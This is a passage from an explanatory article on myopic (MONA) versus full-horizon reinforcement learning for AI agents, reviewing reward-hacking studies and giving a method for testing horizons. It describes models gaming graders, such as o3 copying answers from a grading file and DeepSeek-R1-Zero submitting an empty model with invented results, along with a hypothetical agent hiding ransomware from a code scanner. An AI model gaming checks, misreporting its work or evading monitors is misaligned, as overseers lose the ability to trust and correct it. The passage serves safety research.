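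They justify this by arguing that the task is "one-step recoverable", meaning that the agent can write a correct program on the next turn whatever it has written so far. A program's correctness depends only on the problem, so the program with the highest immediate reward is also the best choice in the long run. A mistake wastes one turn, and over T turns with an error rate of ε the total loss grows in proportion to εT. If a mistake could ruin every later turn, the loss could grow in proportion to εT². With a 1% error rate over 20 turns, εT is 0.2 and εT² is 4.

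*COBALT* (2026) adopts the same argument and defines the condition as no action having an advantage below −1 under the best policy. This condition is weak, because any task whose rewards are never negative and add up to at most 1 satisfies it, even if a bad first step makes success impossible. One-step credit works for these programs because of the stronger property that earlier attempts don't affect whether a new program is correct.

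Jain and colleagues tested the method on two standard collections of programming problems. These are the success rates when the model gave one answer per turn:

| Method | MBPP, 1B model | HumanEval, 1B model | MBPP, 8B model | HumanEval, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 38.9% | 29.3% | 58.9% | 60.4% |
| Imitating successful conversations | 36.7% | 33.5% | 57.7% | 59.8% |
| Single-step rewards | 37.9% | 35.4% | 62.3% | 57.9% |

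Single-step rewards did better than imitation in three of the four columns, but in two columns the model with no further training did best. The study did not include full-horizon RL, so we can't tell from it whether a longer horizon would have done better.

When earlier actions can't affect later rewards, a short horizon doesn't reduce performance, but it isn't needed for safety either, because the agent has no way to set up a multi-step hack. Once the agent can write its own tests, delete a file or email a customer, an early action can help or harm everything that follows, so the choice of horizon matters for both performance and safety.

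### Why adding up step scores can backfire

Approving each step does not help if the trainer then adds up the scores carelessly. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) used a process reward model, which scores each step of a written solution for correctness, to train models to solve maths problems. When they added up the scores as in ordinary RL, the models learned to write introductory thinking and never solve the problem, because introductory steps are easy to get right.

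They replaced the sum with a minimum. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its credit, and later steps get none. The invented scores below show the difference for a solution with three sound preparatory steps and a wrong answer.

| Step | Score | Credit with a sum | Credit with a minimum | Credit at a horizon of one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First thought | 0.8 | 2.0 | −0.6 | 0.8 |
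| Second thought | 0.8 | 1.2 | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| Third thought | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| Calculation | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Wrong answer | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

When step rewards are summed, training encourages the preparatory thoughts and discourages the attempt to solve the problem. The model can also keep raising the total by adding more preparatory thoughts, much like the praise loop in Knox and Stone's experiments. Using the minimum step reward instead means that extra good steps can't compensate for a bad one.

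In experiments with three models, training with sums collapsed almost immediately. Training with minimums reached about the same accuracy as training on checked final answers, in about 30% of the steps. It was still open to hacking, and the best results came from adding checked answers for a tenth of the problems.

The last column shows that a short horizon would not solve this problem by itself. A one-step agent choosing between another safe thought, worth 0.8, and a risky calculation, worth 0.2, would also keep thinking. To prevent this, its judge would have to score steps by how much they help to finish the problem, as non-myopic approval is supposed to do. The minimum rule keeps a long horizon but removes the incentive to pile up good scores. *Stop Summation* is therefore strong evidence against summing correctness scores, but much weaker evidence for one-step training.

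### Do agents cheat more on longer tasks?

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek realistic computer tasks that could be solved honestly but also offered shortcuts. In one task, the model had to search a 50-megabyte log for certain records, which takes about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 instead found a file meant for the grading program and copied the answers, using only two calls. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the program that would check its work, found that the program never opened the trained model, and submitted an empty file in place of the model, along with invented results.

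The share of runs with such exploits ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier. Every model also had a higher rate on harder versions, which required more honest work but offered the same shortcuts:

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
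| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Thaman also linked tasks into chains, with each task using the previous one's results. Exploits were rare in chains of one or two tasks, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five and then levelled off. The fifth task was the first that the grader checked against data the agent could not see. Thaman suggests that shortcuts become more attractive when an agent can no longer check its own work.

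This rise is weaker evidence than the differences between models. Each model attempted only five chains of each length, so a single exploit changed its exploit rate at that length by 20 percentage points. Longer chains also give an agent more chances to cheat. An agent with a constant 2% chance of cheating on each task would cheat in 4% of two-task chains and 13% of seven-task chains.

Chain length describes the test rather than how the model was trained, so the result is not evidence against training with long optimisation horizons. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest exploit rate in the benchmark even though, according to *Stop Summation*, it learned from a reward for each complete response, which is a horizon of one when counted in turns. DeepSeek-V3, which shares its architecture and initial training but relied more on imitating examples, had a rate of 0.6%. Because the two models differ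 in all of their later training, we can't attribute the gap to RL alone, and certainly not to the horizon.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested training on rewards in a more controlled setting, a set of simple grid games turned into text. Each game has an observed reward and a hidden measure of what the designers wanted. RL on models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters increased the observed reward but not the hidden measure, because the models settled on the first strategy that earned reward and stopped exploring. Assigning credit more finely did not fix this. A one-step agent without good approval could have the same problem, since it too would favour whatever was rewarded immediately.

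### The dispute over adoption

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues wrote that MONA was probably unnecessary for the agents of the time. Those agents were weak and mostly used where little was at stake, so developers could usually find a reward hack and correct the reward before the hack did serious harm. The researchers recommended better monitoring first, and expected a MONA agent to earn less observed reward almost by definition.

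Farquhar and colleagues made an exception for developers who could not tolerate even a low rate of disguised failures of some safety property and did not trust their monitor to catch them all. Suppose an agent trained to make money begins sending ransomware, and a scanner of outgoing code catches it. If the trainer then penalises whatever the scanner detects, ordinary RL may teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. A MONA agent would have no reason to learn this, because compressing the code would not look more useful to its overseer. They concluded that developers should combine full-horizon RL with a monitor's score only if they are willing to tolerate hidden reasoning.

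Some safety researchers doubt that a short horizon would be worth the lost performance, even for agents considerably stronger than today's. They accept that a long-range hack could go unnoticed, but think it unlikely in the systems that developers will soon use for research. They would rather give up that performance for other precautions, such as using weaker models where possible or restricting what an agent can do.

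The disagreement depends on how much performance a short horizon loses, how often ordinary RL would produce hidden hacks, and how much harm those hacks would do. Suppose a successful task is worth 1, and a short horizon lowers the success rate from 80% to 70%, an average loss of 0.1 per task. If ordinary RL would produce a hidden hack in one task in a thousand, and the short horizon prevents it, the average hack must do more than 100 times as much harm as a success does good for the short horizon to be worthwhile. If the rate is one task in ten, the short horizon breaks even when the average hack does as much harm as a success does good. Nobody has good estimates of either the performance loss or the hack rate.

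Supporters of MONA answer that a hack can go unnoticed and still measurably reduce performance. A coding agent might learn to leave out error checks because its programs then run faster. When the programs fail months later, the engineers might blame bad luck. If they compared this agent with a myopically trained one, they might find that the second agent's code caused fewer faults, even if they never discovered why. In that case, measuring true performance would remove part of the short horizon's apparent disadvantage.

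Developers also have a reason to experiment with MONA now, because good approval is difficult to design and a developer who first tries the method in an emergency will probably do it badly. This does not necessarily justify using it in products.

Most published work on training agents has gone in a different direction. In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind, where the MONA team also worked, aimed to improve performance. They supplemented sparse rewards with rewards for milestones and raised the success rate of an agent based on the open model Gemma 3 12B from 6.4% to 43.0%. This work doesn't show what horizons developers use for their commercial models, which they seldom disclose.

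The original advice now fits some agents better than others. Its premise that agents are weak and have little at stake no longer holds well, since *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, already treats the safety of agents that run unattended for long periods as a separate field. But the advice to fix the environment first still has good support. Thaman reduced exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% by restricting access to files and checking results more strictly, while task success stayed about the same (83.2% before and 82.8% after). No experiment has shown that a short horizon reduces exploits as much on realistic tasks with so little loss of task success.

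Those precautions work against shortcuts someone has thought of. Thaman's figures are also lower bounds, because the logs may not reveal unfamiliar exploits. When a developer can check the final result independently, a long horizon with strict checks is probably the better choice. A short horizon is easier to justify when the agent helps write its own tests, when its reward includes a monitor's score, or when the same reviewer will judge its later work. More agents work under these conditions now than in January 2025.

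### How to test a horizon

A developer who is unsure can measure the trade-off on their own task:

1. Keep the step size, rewards, approval and amount of training fixed, and vary only the horizon, for example 1, 4, 16 and the full episode. Use a cut-off, because a discount also rewards speed. Train several agents at each setting.
2. Measure true performance throughout training with something that never affects the reward, such as hidden tests or a later expert review. Look for the point where observed reward keeps rising and true performance stops.
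3. Change something that should not matter and leave the rest alone. Farquhar and colleagues swapped the nationality on loan applications. For a coding agent, the developer could replace the tests it wrote with independent ones before it writes the program, and then score both versions on the same hidden tests.
4. Plant a harmless hack of known length and confirm that the full-horizon agents find it. If they don't, a clean result at shorter horizons may only mean that training was too weak.

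The results might look like these invented figures, in which the last column shows how much performance changes after the swap:

| Horizon | Observed reward | True performance | Change after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| 16 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Full episode | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.52 |

A horizon of 16 has the best true performance, but the swap suggests that the agent has begun to rely on something it shouldn't. A cautious developer would choose 4, or find out what changed between 4 and 16 before using a longer horizon. Full myopia would lower performance on this task from 0.65 to 0.54.

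It also helps to read what the agents wrote. In one of Çağatan and Zhao's games, a Qwen model scored very well on the hidden measure of whether it would let people interrupt it. It did so because it mistook the interruption square for an object to collect and walked into it.

Detecting rare hacks requires many test episodes. If an agent hacks in 1% of episodes, a tester needs about 300 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one hack. At 0.1%, the tester needs about 3,000. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of zero in the Reward Hacking Benchmark is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.3%.
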